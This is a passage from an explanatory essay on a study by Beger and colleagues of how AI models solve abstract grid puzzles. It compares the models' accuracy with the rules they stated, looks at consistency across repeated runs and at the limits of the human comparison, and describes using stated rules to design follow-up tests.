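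The models' accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether they had found the intended rule. When the puzzles were given as pictures rather than text, a critic who saw only the wrong grids would instead have underestimated the models. o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini solved 5.8% but stated the rule for 23.5%. Apparently they often found the rule but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they had trouble judging a grid's size from an image.

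The rule a model states might not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but doesn't prove that the models followed them. Beger and colleagues also ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. So a model doesn't always solve a particular puzzle the same way, even if the overall proportion of rules in each category is stable.

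The comparison with people is less secure than it looks in the table. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7%. People also saw colours instead of numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with numbers. They challenge the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstract reasoning, and the unintended rules are enough to undermine it.

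Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025, all of which now have successors that their percentages don't cover. Newer models might find the intended rules more often, but higher scores alone wouldn't show this, since o3 had the highest score of the three on the text version and also tied for the highest rate of unintended rules.

An experimenter can also use stated rules to choose which changes to try next. If a model's stated rule is to sort colours by their code numbers, she can renumber the colours and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged. A model that had found the middle colour should still find it, whereas one that relied on the numbers will often go wrong. In the terms of the earlier calculation, that failure would be much more probable if the model lacked the intended idea than if it had it. The experimenter would also have predicted the failure from the model's own explanation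 of a correct answer, instead of searching through thousands of inputs to find one.
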